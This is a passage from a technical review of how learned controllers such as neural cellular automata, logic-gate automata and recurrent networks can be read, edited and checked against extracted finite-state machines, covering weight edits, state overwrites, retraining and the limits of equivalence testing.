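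The stronger evidence comes from transplanting hidden states. Guichard and Nichele trained one NCA as a teacher, let it process a digit and copied its five hidden channels into a new student NCA before the student's first step. Students that received these states during both training and testing learned much better from a few examples than students that didn't. This was true even when the teacher had seen only the digits 0 to 5 and the student had to recognise all ten, so the hidden state must contain information that is useful beyond the teacher's own digits. However, the student learned its weights while receiving these states, so the experiment doesn't show that two independently trained NCAs encode information in the same way.

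### Changing the states while the weights stay the same

All cells share one rule, so differences between them have to come from their states. Designers can use this to make one NCA do several things. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) reserve some channels for a binary code, the genome, which they set before the run. Three genome channels give eight codes, one for each of eight trained textures. Setting the code selects a trained behaviour without changing the rule.

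Different cells in the same grid can have different codes. Catrina and colleagues use this to join textures in stripes, rings or patches without further training, and they smooth the transitions by giving cells along the borders intermediate code values. One texture can still gradually spread into another, but they report that larger grids reduce the problem.

An NCA trained on one texture could repair itself after ordinary training, but an NCA trained on several tended to fill damaged areas with patches of the wrong textures. Catrina and colleagues define damage as replacing all of a cell's channels with random values, which presumably scrambles the code as well. When they included damaged grids in the training, the multi-texture NCA could restore patches with a radius of up to 25 pixels, and usually those of up to 35 pixels. Above about 45 pixels, whether it succeeded depended on chance.

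*A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) replaces the binary code with a continuous task vector. Its NCA has 211,000 weights and marks organs, bones and muscles in CT scans. The vector specifies which structure to mark. Every cell receives the vector, and two small networks turn it into factors that multiply signals inside the update rule. A factor near zero switches a signal off. The task therefore changes the calculation each cell performs without changing the stored weights.

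During training, a genetic algorithm searches for good vectors by combining and randomly changing the best ones so far. For a new structure, the search needs only one scan with the correct area marked. Kalkhof and colleagues measure accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. Two areas of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels score 60%.

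| Structures | NCA | MedSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in the NCA's training | 84.5% | 75.8% |
| 6 not in its training | 60.4% | 73.4% |

MedSAM is a general medical model with about 93 million weights. The vector selects a trained behaviour for the first 15 structures, but it has to produce an untrained one for the other six. This works best when the new structure resembles a familiar one. The score was 73% for a lobe of the left lung but only about 50% for the bladder and the stomach. The NCA also needs a hint about where to start. Without one, its average score on new structures fell to 7%, so the vector alone doesn't control the result.

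Changing an NCA's cell states can also make it behave in ways its designers did not intend. *On Growth and Form, and Function* mentions attacks that "hijack" a trained NCA through its cell states without changing its weights. In a 2021 study of adversarial reprogramming, Randazzo and colleagues also placed foreign cells with a different rule among the normal ones. The normal cells still applied their own rule correctly, but to false information from their neighbours.

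These attacks neither select a trained behaviour nor alter the original rule. But the distinction becomes blurred if the interference continues. Suppose an attacker multiplies every cell's state by a matrix A after each step. The grid then follows

x' = A(x + m · f(neighbourhood))

where m is the random update mask. This is a new transition function, although f is intact. Even a complete reading of f would therefore not be enough to guarantee what an NCA does. One would also have to know who can write to its cells.

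### Changing the rule itself

The simplest successful edit to an NCA's rule concerns the part that people wrote by hand. In the growing NCA, cells sense direction only through each channel's estimates of horizontal and vertical change, p and q. To rotate the pattern by an angle θ, an engineer can replace these numbers, up to the sign convention for θ, with

p' = p cos θ + q sin θ

q' = q cos θ − p sin θ

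*Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* reports that this makes the NCA grow a rotated pattern without retraining. The edit changes the rule but not the learned weights. It works because the meaning of p and q was known in advance, and because no other part of the rule refers to a fixed direction. The result was not guaranteed, because the square grid does have fixed directions.

The learned weights come without such meanings, so *On Growth and Form, and Function* uses training to find useful changes. It borrows low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for adjusting language models. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds a simple matrix to it:

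W' = W + β · a · b

Here a is a column of numbers, b is a row of numbers, and β sets the strength of the change. The NCA has one layer that turns 96 numbers into 96 and another that turns 96 into 32. A column and a row for each layer come to

(96 + 96) + (96 + 32) = 320

trainable numbers, or 2.6% of the NCA's 12,416 weights and constants. This doesn't mean that the edit is confined to a small part of the network. Multiplying a column by a row fills an entire matrix, so these 320 numbers can change all 12,288 connection weights at once.

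The study calls such a change a regulatory handle. One handle controls width and another controls height, and both were trained on a single fish emoji in 25 combinations of sizes. To scale the fish by a factor d, one sets β proportional to log d, so doubling and halving are equal steps in opposite directions. The handles also worked for sizes between and somewhat beyond the trained ones. Without further training, they resized a different fish, a lizard and a fire extinguisher, and largely preserved their details.

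All these NCAs share the same base weights, trained on 120 emojis together, with a separate LoRA adjustment for each emoji. The researchers don't expect the handles to transfer to independently trained NCAs, because even two that behave identically probably have incompatible weights. The ambiguity of weights described earlier therefore limits editing as well as reading.

The researchers then looked for controls that had not been explicitly trained. They collected LoRA adjustments for about 25,000 emojis and calculated the directions in which the weights varied most. The first two directions correlated with width and height, at about 0.7. Moving the weights along them stretched or shrank the patterns but also changed their brightness. Another direction, the average difference between one designer's emojis and all the rest, added that designer's typical black outline and made the patterns smaller.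 A further direction could split a pattern into two copies.

These side effects show how hard it is to isolate one property. The trained handles for size avoided the change in brightness, probably because training penalised any difference from the correctly scaled image. A direction calculated from many finished NCAs also captures properties that tend to occur with the desired one. For example, the black outline came with a smaller size because that designer's emojis are smaller on average.

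The trained and calculated directions for size had almost nothing in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. So there are at least two quite different ways to make the same patterns wider, and finding one doesn't show that it is the rule's natural control for width. Not every property seems to have such a direction. The researchers looked for a general change that would give self-repair to NCAs that lack it, but their first attempts failed. An engineer can use the directions that do work to change a pattern predictably without knowing how the cells produce the change.

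### Rules made of logic gates

Another approach is to train NCAs whose rule is exact from the start. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) replace the numbers in each cell with bits and the neural network with a circuit of logic gates. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four input combinations can give 0 or 1. The wiring is fixed, and training determines the type of each gate.

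Training needs small, gradual changes, so during training the bits can take any value between 0 and 1, and each gate is a mixture of all 16 types. AND becomes a · b, and OR becomes a + b − a · b. For the inputs 0.8 and 0.5, AND gives 0.4 and OR gives 0.9. A gate that is 70% AND and 30% OR therefore outputs

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

After training, each gate becomes its most probable type, in this case AND. The finished circuit handles only 0s and 1s, so rounding errors can't build up during long runs of the grid.

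Miotti and colleagues first trained a circuit to reproduce the Game of Life, in which each cell is one bit. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. The training data included all of them, and the trained circuit gets every one right. Because every cell uses the same circuit, this proves that it follows the rules of the Game of Life on a grid of any size.

The circuit is nevertheless hard to read. It uses 336 of its 3,199 gates, not counting those that merely pass a bit along. The rule is simple: a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. An engineer could build this from standard adding circuits with a few dozen gates. Someone who had only the 336 gates would find it easier to list the output for each of the 512 cases and look for a pattern than to trace the wiring.

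The second task was to turn random bits into a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares on a 16 × 16 grid within 20 steps. Each cell had eight bits, but only one counted as the visible result. Miotti and colleagues compared the grid with the target only at the end, as in the growing NCA. The trained circuit used 22 gates, but only five remained after they removed those with no connection to the output. They don't say how many gates remained after pruning the Game of Life circuit, so some of its 336 gates may be unnecessary too.

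The five-gate rule did more than its training required. It produced the checkerboard on a larger grid when given four times as many steps. When Miotti and colleagues disabled a large block of cells, the rest of the pattern remained intact, and when they switched the block back on, the pattern repaired itself. The pattern also formed when a random 60% of the cells updated at each step, although all cells had updated together during training. A second circuit, trained with such random updates, made fewer errors when parts of the grid failed.

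Such a circuit is exact, and at the level of a single cell it can also be understandable. Five gates with two inputs each depend on at most ten bits, so a table of what they do has at most 1,024 rows. A reader can check each row by hand, which is impossible with 8,000 weights.

The 16 × 16 grid has 2,048 bits, so it has far too many states to list, and explaining its behaviour still requires an argument about how the pattern forms. For the left rule in the row of four cells, the argument is simple. The first cell is correct after one step because it reads the fixed edge, and each further cell becomes correct one step after its left neighbour. This proves that the rule works for a row of any length.

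The checkerboard may have a similar explanation, since it spreads from the bottom left to the top right and the edges of the grid were fixed during training. But that explanation would also have to account for why the checkerboard circuit contains damage in the tests, when a broken cell under the left rule spoils everything behind it.

Miotti and colleagues then trained circuits for a lizard outline and for a pattern with several colours. They note that the lizard requires more memorisation than the checkerboard because its shape is arbitrary. A circuit that grows the lizard has to contain the details of its outline in some form, so even a perfect description of the circuit might not be much shorter than the circuit itself.

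## How can a learned controller be edited, and what else does an edit change?

An engineer can change one gate in a circuit of five logic gates and then recheck its whole truth table. The parts of an ordinary network are harder to separate, and there are five main ways to edit one. Changing the network's weights and overwriting its hidden state while it runs can both work with a partial extraction. The other three methods need an extracted machine that covers the whole task. After editing that machine, an engineer can run it instead of the network, build a new network from it, or retrain the old network on behaviour it generates.

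### From every second signal to every third

Suppose the every-second-signal controller should act on every third signal instead. Its table needs a new state between "waiting" and "armed":

| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | stay waiting, no action | go to one signal, no action |
| One signal | stay in one signal, no action | go to armed, no action |
| Armed | stay armed, no action | go to waiting, act |

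Only one existing entry changes, and the new state adds a row. In the Moore version, two existing entries change because a signal leads to "armed" from both "waiting" and "just acted".

It is not obvious how to add the new row to the two-unit network. Its memory is s = u + v, and a signal changes s to |s − 1|, so s switches between 0 and 1. The network could hold s = 2 during a pause, but the formula for y would then give 1 without any signal, so the controller would act at every step of the pause. The next signal would also lower s to 1 instead of returning it to 0.

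Two units are nevertheless enough for the new task:

u' = max(0, u − 3v + x)

v' = max(0, u − 3v + x − 2)

y = max(0, u − 3v + x − 2)

The memory is now u − 3v, which goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and returns to 0 on the third signal. Five of the nine original weights and the constant in the formula for y have changed, and v has gained a constant. No single change corresponds to the new state.

The edit would have been easier if training had produced a different network for the original task, such as this one:

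u' = max(0, u − 2v + x)

v' = max(0, u − 2v + x − 1)

y = max(0, u − 2v + x − 1)

This network also acts on every second signal. An engineer can make it act on every third just by replacing 2v with 3v and the constant 1 with 2 throughout. The difficulty of an edit therefore depends partly on which of many possible networks training happened to produce.

### Success, side effects and persistence

According to *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), an edit to a robot's controller should improve closed-loop success under a changed instruction while preserving useful behaviour under the original instruction and its paraphrases. An edit can therefore be measured by its success, which is how often the edited controller shows the new behaviour where it should, and its side effects, which are how often the controller's behaviour changes elsewhere. A controller with memory needs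 a third measure, persistence, which is whether both results hold over a long closed-loop run.

A rise in the total number of successful runs can hide failures that an edit introduces. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes an edit to a robot policy that misread an instruction. A compact version of the edit raised the number of successful runs from 19 to 102 out of 128; it fixed 86 runs and broke 3. When the edit was tested on 15 other tasks, two improved and none became detectably worse. On one of the improved tasks, picking up a pair of glasses, successes rose from 22 to 44 out of 64, but 9 runs that had succeeded before now failed.

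To count side effects, an engineer has to specify what should stay the same. When the edit changes the controller to act on every third signal, the engineer could require that it still never acts without a signal, is still unaffected by pauses, and still never acts on two successive signals. The engineer can't require the same output, because the edit is supposed to change the output in almost every long run.

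Persistence needs its own test because a small error may appear only after several cycles. Suppose an engineer writes 2.9 instead of 3 in the new two-unit network, and an output above 0.5 counts as an action. The output is exactly 1 on the third signal and 0.81 on the sixth, so the controller acts correctly both times. But each cycle leaves a remainder in the memory. On the ninth signal the output is 0.12, and the controller doesn't act until the tenth.

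Rare random failures also add up. If each decision by an edited controller has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the controller has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a failure.

### Running the edited machine

The most direct route is to run the edited machine, because the engineer then changes the same table that controls the system. The machine must match the network closely and have an entry for every input that can occur in each state. If the inputs are images, the system also needs the part of the network that turns them into symbols.

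The extracted machine still has any performance loss caused by extraction. For example, the extracted Breakout machine gets about half the original score, so an edit would start from that lower score.

The machines that Papazov and colleagues extract by distance have missing entries, which an unedited controller may never reach. An edit can make these gaps a problem because, in a closed loop, the edited controller acts differently and so receives different observations, which can lead it to the missing entries.

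Merged states can also spread an edit to situations where the engineer didn't want it. Suppose the engineer wants the original controller to ignore the first signal after it is switched on, but otherwise behave as before. In the two-state table, "waiting" covers both the start and the time after each action. If the engineer changes its row so that a signal leaves the controller waiting, the controller never becomes armed and never acts. The engineer can instead split the state by adding a starting state that goes to "waiting" on the first signal.

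Merging these two situations was correct for the old behaviour, because nothing the controller did depended on the difference, but the new behaviour does depend on it. An engineer who can see the table may notice this, but it is much harder to notice when a state covers thousands of game frames, as in the Ms. Pac-Man machine. An unminimised machine may instead contain several copies of the same state, and an edit that misses one of them works only some of the time.

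A brief search turned up no study that gives an extracted machine a new behaviour, runs it and measures the side effects. The closest is the pruning experiment by Danesh and colleagues, who removed branches from extracted machines and ran them again. They found the removable branches by trial and aimed to keep the old score. The experiment shows that a machine can still work after large changes to its table, but not that an engineer can use the table to produce a chosen new behaviour.

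### Building a network from the table

An engineer can also turn the edited table back into a network. Papazov and colleagues prove that a network with d hidden numbers can exactly reproduce any grid controller with d states. Their construction represents each state by a vector with a single 1, so the three states of the every-third-signal controller become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When there is no signal, the update leaves the vector as it is. When a signal arrives, it multiplies the vector by this matrix:

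```
0 0 1
1 0 0
0 1 0
```

The matrix moves the 1 from the first place to the second, then to the third, then back to the first. Each input also has a second matrix, which gives the scores for "no action" and "act". Each table entry sets one weight to 1 for the next state and one for the action, and all other weights are 0. On the grid, each entry sets three weights to 1: one for the next state, one for the symbol the controller writes, and one for its move.

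This network's weights are all 0s and 1s, so it has no rounding errors to build up. The same theorem includes a softmax version that needs d + 1 hidden numbers. Its lead for the correct action over the others shrinks by a constant factor at every step. That lead stays positive in exact arithmetic, but a real computer would eventually round it to zero. Papazov and colleagues also give a softmax version with d hidden numbers. It relies on weights so extreme that the computer rounds every unwanted probability to exactly zero.

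The idea of building a network from a table is much older. Researchers call it rule insertion. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes a type of network that suits it, with the update

hᵢ' = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ xₖ)

where the sum runs over all j and k. Here xₖ is 1 for the current input symbol and 0 for the others, and g is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Each weight Wᵢⱼₖ corresponds to a possible table entry, namely that input k leads from state j to state i. The paper credits Omlin and Giles with proving in 1996 that such networks can encode finite-state machines stably.

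Stability needs a proof because g never reaches exactly 0 or 1. As a simplified example, suppose a unit should stay at 1 during a pause. The weight for this table entry is H, and the unit has a constant of −H/2. If H = 3, the unit's value falls to 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66 over the first three steps. It then approaches 0.5, as would a unit that started at 0, so the network loses its state. If H = 10, the value settles at about 0.993 and the state is preserved.

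A network built from the table starts with only what the table contains, so building one has the same requirements as running the machine. It also loses everything the old network did that the table leaves out, such as its response to a half-strength signal. The main advantage is that the new network can be trained further. Giles and Omlin wrote a paper on the "extraction, insertion and refinement" of rules in recurrent networks, which *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) cites. Further training could, for example, teach the network to handle noisy inputs, but it could also make the inserted rule less exact, so an engineer should extract the machine again afterwards and compare it with the edited table.

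### Changing the weights

Editing the original network's weights keeps the parts nobody has decoded, which matters most when the extraction is partial. The engineer needs to know which weights produce the behaviour and what else those weights do. The second is usually harder to determine because a network uses the same weights for several purposes. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even one weight can affect a network's output globally.

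For example, an engineer might try to make the every-second-signal network count more slowly by halving the effect of a signal on u and v. The first signal then raises s from 0 to 0.5, but the second lowers it back to 0, because the weights that record a signal also cancel the previous one. The network still responds to every second signal, but with an output of 0.5 instead of 1.

Weights are easier to isolate in some networks than in others. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes a network for an addition task in which only one recurrent unit fed back into the recurrent layer. An engineer who wanted to change that network's memory would know to look at that unit. But when a network applies the same kernels to every square of a grid, an edit to a kernel affects every square.

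### The Sokoban weight edit

The Sokoban network provides the most detailed example of a weight edit based on a partial reading. Taufeeque and colleagues had already found levels that it fails to solve. One is a simple zig-zag corridor on an n × n board. The network solves it up to n = 15 but fails at n = 16 and above, no matter how many extra steps it gets before moving. Another is a "backtrack level", where the first route the network explores leads to a dead end. The network solves it at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40.

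Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in the path channels, where activation fades as a path grows, and the network can't extend a path beyond about 10 to 15 squares. This makes sense because it trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where it rarely needed longer paths. They therefore multiplied two sets of kernels in the network's layers by 1.2. One set carries the hidden state of the layer below into the update, and the other carries the layer's own previous hidden state. The edited network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the backtrack level up to 40 × 40.

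A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters so much. Suppose each square passes 80% of its activation to the next:

| Factor | Passed on per square | Left after 15 squares | Left after 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 54% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 112% | 550% | 9,300% |

The gates prevent such growth in the real network, but with a factor of 1.4 the plan still got stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 backtrack level. The network could no longer abandon the wrong path, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Taufeeque and colleagues say that factors above 1.2 can help on even larger levels but can also make the network brittle.

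The edit is a success for the partial reading, because a diagnosis made from the channels led to a repair that worked. But the evidence is limited. Taufeeque and colleagues report results for only two hand-made level designs, at several sizes. They give no solve rate for ordinary 10 × 10 levels after the edit, so its side effects are unknown. These could be large, because the same kernels extend paths, erase them and make directions compete.

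Running the edited network on the larger levels from the 2024 paper would show whether the edit helps beyond the two designs. The unedited network solved 64 of 484 levels with both sides longer than 10 squares, and 38 of 203 with only one side longer. The controller's original final network accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with the 135-weight formula described earlier for larger boards. The tests therefore don't show how the complete original controller would respond to the edit.

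The edited network still fails on much larger levels because activation fades again. Scaling all the weights worked less well than the edit, as did scaling only subsets such as the kernels of the path channels. The path-channel result is surprising because those channels hold the plan. It suggests that other, less well understood channels also help keep a long path active.

### Edits by language models

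In several 2026 studies, language models edited the weights of other networks directly, without training, which the studies call weight-space programming. Some of the repaired networks are controllers. However, the game policies in the following example are feedforward networks, so they have no memory and can't be used to test persistence in a hidden state.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a language model received the weights of a failing policy and had to repair it in a single reply. It made five attempts per network, and the researcher tested each over 1,024 episodes. For MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every edit turned one hidden unit into a detector for the car's direction of travel and made its signal strong enough to override the trained units. For LunarLander, every edit rebuilt a well-known handwritten landing program inside the network.

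These edits replace the learned rule that determines what the controller does, even though they can leave most of the old weights unchanged. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour an edit preserves.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how two language models repaired the same trained tractor controller. GPT-6 Astra edited the existing network, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 deleted it and wrote a new controller. Both repairs worked. The new controller had few weights and was readable, but it lost what the original had learned in training, such as looking ahead. The edited network kept this but remained hard to read. The paper recommends that engineers state in the specification whether to keep or replace the network, because otherwise the choice is left to the language model.

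A successful edit doesn't show that the person or language model who made it understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that the edit may have come from search instead. Trial and error optimises only what the tests measure, so an edit found this way may have side effects that the tests miss. *WeightBench* (2026) notes that repairing one failure doesn't mean that a network's other abilities survive. New behaviour may be easier to write as code first. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

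### Overwriting the hidden state

Overwriting the hidden state leaves the transition function unchanged. To make this edit, an engineer needs to know which vector represents the desired state and when to write it. The interventions on Sokoban channels were edits of this kind. They changed individual moves without giving the network a new rule.

A small supervising program could make the network act on every third signal. After the first signal, the program resets the network from "armed" to (0, 0), which is "waiting". The second signal arms the network again, and the third makes it act. To reset the network only after the first signal of each three, the program must store whether it has already done so since the last action. The new state is therefore in the supervising program instead of the network.

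It is easier to put a network into a chosen state when its states form separate clusters. The 2020 study of regular languages found that networks trained with noise in their hidden units represent each machine state as a cluster of hidden vectors and jump between clusters as they read. An engineer can set the state by copying in a vector from the middle of its cluster, and a small error should do little harm because the network was trained with similar errors. This doesn't work for a state that the task never required, because the network has no cluster for it.

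An overwritten state may also fail to last. The network's next update acts on it, and a new observation can restore the old plan. One solution is to repeat the edit at every step. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) does this for a group of robots that already know how to navigate and should now also keep a formation. A second, trained policy chooses numbers m and c at each step and changes selected features a of a hidden layer:

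a' = m · a + c

A second policy edits the controller's activations while the original weights stay fixed. This improved the robots' formation score about 3.2-fold and largely preserved their navigation. However, the result depended on how the second policy chose its edits, and with one alternative method the collision-free rate dropped to 2.6%. Keeping the weights fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that the old skills survive, because a bad edit to the activations can disrupt them as much as a change to the weights can.

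### Retraining on the edited machine's behaviour

The last route is to use the edited machine as a teacher. The engineer runs it, records its inputs and actions, and trains a network to produce the same actions from the same inputs. Training finds the weights, so the engineer doesn't have to, and it can start from the original network.

Papazov and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks and GRUs on traces of a machine's actions. The networks learned binary addition from 25 traces and passed tests with 5,000 digits, and they learned binary multiplication from 100 traces and passed tests with 1,000 digits. The traces came from machines designed by hand, but edited machines could generate the same kind of trace. Because the networks were trained from scratch, the experiments don't show what happens to an existing controller's other skills.

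The record must contain enough information to determine the new rule. Suppose the task is to act on every third signal, but no training sequence has more than five signals. A controller that acts on the third signal and never again would fit every sequence perfectly. The record must also include situations that the new controller will itself cause, because a network can imitate recorded outputs well and still fail in a closed loop.

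Retraining an existing network can also unintentionally change other behaviour. *Arachne* (2019), which repairs image classifiers by searching for better values for selected weights, attributes this partly to the usual training objective, which rewards overall accuracy without protecting particular behaviours. In the multirobot study, training the original policy directly on the formation task had a similar effect. Performance was competitive at first, while the robots still had most of their navigation skills, but deteriorated as training continued. An engineer can reduce this risk by including old behaviours in the training data, but only for the behaviours they think to include.

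Designers can avoid much of this trouble if they know in advance which behaviour will need to change. For example, the universal controller that Papazov and colleagues trained reads its program from the grid, so an engineer can change what it does by editing that program, without altering the network.

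## What does a partly known transition function make possible, and what not?

An engineer who edits an extracted machine, or proves something about it, would like to know that it matches the network on every input. For the every-second-signal controller, six checks are enough to show this. The network starts at (0, 0) and the table at "waiting". The engineer applies both inputs to this pair, then to every new pair of network state and table state that comes up. Only three pairs occur: (0, 0) with "waiting", and each of the two vectors for "armed" with "armed". For each pair and each input, the network and the table choose the same action, so they agree on every sequence of 0s and 1s.

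For a large network, this search would take far too long, and no other method can succeed for every network. Engineers therefore usually have to work with a rule they only partly know.

### Why no method can certify every match

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether it is equivalent to a given probabilistic finite-state machine. The networks have one recurrent layer and output probabilities for the next symbol, and their numbers can have unlimited digits.

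The proof builds on a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine. A single unit stores a whole stack of bits as one number, so the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 0.265625. A longer stack needs more digits, so the proof assumes unlimited precision.

In the simulating network, one unit stays at 0 until the Turing machine halts. Until then, the network gives probability 1/2 to another letter "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string. A finite-state machine with one state can give these same probabilities at every step. The network and the one-state machine are therefore equivalent exactly if the Turing machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine. So no algorithm can always calculate a distance between a network and a finite-state machine, because the distance is zero only if they are equivalent.

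The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular networks, such as the six checks above. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the theorem holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

They have a more favourable result for networks whose probabilities over all strings add up to 1. For these, an algorithm can decide whether the network and the machine give any string probabilities that differ by more than some number c. It lists strings until those listed account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both. Every remaining string has a probability of at most c in both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. But we learn little from this about rare strings, which may be the dangerous ones for a controller.

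Limiting the length of the strings makes exact equivalence decidable but EXP-hard, meaning the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Exponential growth is less of a problem here because a length limit of one million adds only 20 binary digits to the description.

Finding out whether the network and the machine differ by more than c on any string up to the limit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as many problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Marzouk and de la Higuera remark that this extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. However, the network in the proof ignores its input, and the difficulty comes from the machine, which can take several paths for the same string. The proof therefore doesn't show that comparing a network with a deterministic table is equally hard.

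### What finite precision changes

The numbers in a real network have a limited number of digits, so the search through pairs must eventually end, which makes equivalence decidable in principle. In practice, a hidden state of 64 numbers has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, far too many to search. The search would also have to try every possible input for each pair, and an 80 × 80 greyscale image with 256 levels of brightness can take 2⁵¹²⁰⁰ forms.

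Even with finite precision, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers that use unlimited external memory, such as the grid controllers. Papazov and colleagues (2026) derive this lemma from the halting problem too, and the following example shows the idea.

Suppose two controllers receive an input of n symbols and both simulate the same Turing machine for n steps. The first then writes 1 if the machine has halted and 0 if it hasn't, while the second always writes 0. Every test of these controllers ends, and they agree on all inputs if and only if the machine never halts. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient test length, running all tests up to that length would show whether the machine ever halts.

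An engineer can still compare the tables of two grid controllers on all sequences of symbols, including those that never occur on the grid. This comparison always ends, and if the tables agree, so do the controllers. If the tables disagree, they may do so only on sequences that can't occur.

### What 3,000 agreeing runs show

When engineers cannot prove that the machine matches the network, they can compare the two on random inputs. If the two disagree on a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 runs all agree, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

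Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also covers other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 3,000 agreeing runs give a bound of about 0.15%.

Each run is a whole sequence of inputs, and both systems start afresh for each one. An engineer can't count 3,000 steps of a single run as 3,000 runs, because each step depends on the ones before it.

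The bound holds only for the distribution the engineer draws the inputs from. In an earlier example, an engineer read a weight of 1 as 0.99, so the extracted rule lost the first signal after a pause of 69 steps. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that such a pause begins at a given step is about 1.7 × 10⁻²¹, so no practical number of random tests would reveal the error. But if signals normally arrive hundreds of steps apart, the rule would fail at the second signal.

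The rule of three also assumes that the machine was final before the test. An engineer who corrects the machine after each failed test and then tests it again gives it more chances to pass by luck. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a sample size that allows for this. After n earlier tests, the next one requires

(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2)

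agreeing strings, where ε is the error rate they are willing to tolerate and γ is the chance of wrongly accepting a machine. They set both to 0.0005. The first test then needs about 16,600 strings, and each later test about 1,400 more than the one before.

### How long a run stays inside the known region

If the engineer knows only part of the rule, a run may reach a step that the known part doesn't cover. Suppose each step has a 0.001 probability of this, independently of the other steps. Then only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of 1,000-step runs stay within the known part. A table that covers 99.9% of steps is therefore incomplete for most runs of this length. For 99% of these runs to stay within the known part, the chance of leaving it would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per step.

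However, steps outside the known region often come in clusters. Suppose again that 0.1% of all steps lie outside, but in blocks of 50. A run of 1,000 steps still has one step outside on average, but only about one run in 50 leaves the region. The percentage of covered steps is the same whether or not the outside steps are clustered, so it is better to count runs. If 3,000 full-length runs all stay inside, the rule of three again gives a bound of about 0.1%, this time on the fraction of runs that leave.

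### A table with missing entries

Suppose the recorded runs never contained a pause after the first signal. The extracted table for the every-second-signal controller then has a gap:

| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | stay waiting, no action | go to armed, no action |
| Armed | unknown | go to waiting, act |

Modal transition systems, which *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* attributes to Larsen and Thomsen, are a formal way to reason about such gaps. *On the specification of modal systems* (Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues, 2024) describes their two kinds of transition. An implementation must have all the "must" transitions and is allowed to have the "may" transitions, which include every must transition. An implementation refines the system if it meets these conditions in its current state and in every state it can reach.

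For a controller, we can label each transition with an input and an action. A known entry becomes a must transition. The missing entry becomes two may transitions, one with an action and one without, and both lead to an extra state that Aceto and colleagues call the loosest specification. This state has a may transition back to itself for every label and no must transitions, so every state of every possible machine refines it. Once the controller uses the missing entry, it may do anything from then on. The formalism would also allow the controller to have no transition at all, but we can exclude this because a controller always has a next state.

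Some claims about the controller still follow from the known entries. Starting from "waiting", it acts on the second of two consecutive signals, because this depends on only two entries, both known. We can no longer conclude that it never acts without a signal, because the missing entry might contain an action.

How much remains possible also depends on what the engineer knows about the missing part of the transition function. For example, the engineer might know that an armed controller is either waiting or armed after a pause, but not know which of the two it is or whether it acts.

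| Claim | Complete table | Next state is waiting or armed | Anything possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "waiting", it acts on the second of two consecutive signals | true | true | true |
| It never acts on two successive signals | true | true | maybe |
| It never acts without a signal | true | maybe | maybe |

The second claim holds in the middle column because every signal that triggers an action still leads to "waiting", where the next signal only arms the controller. In the last column, a pause could lead to an unlisted state in which the controller acts on every signal.

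*Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) uses the same three verdicts (true, false and maybe) for models in which some facts about the states are unknown. "True" means the property holds however the gaps are filled. In *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (2016), a definite verdict likewise doesn't depend on the missing parts.

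A method can answer "maybe" even when every possible entry would give the same answer. For example, "the controller acts or doesn't act" is true whatever the missing entry is, but a method that evaluates the two halves separately gets "maybe" for each and so "maybe" for the whole. Menghi and colleagues describe a stricter definition that avoids this by considering every way of filling the gaps.

An engineer can get such verdicts from an ordinary model checker by treating the missing entries as an opponent's moves. A property is true if it holds whatever the opponent does, and false if it fails on a path made only of known entries. Otherwise, the engineer can treat it as undecided.

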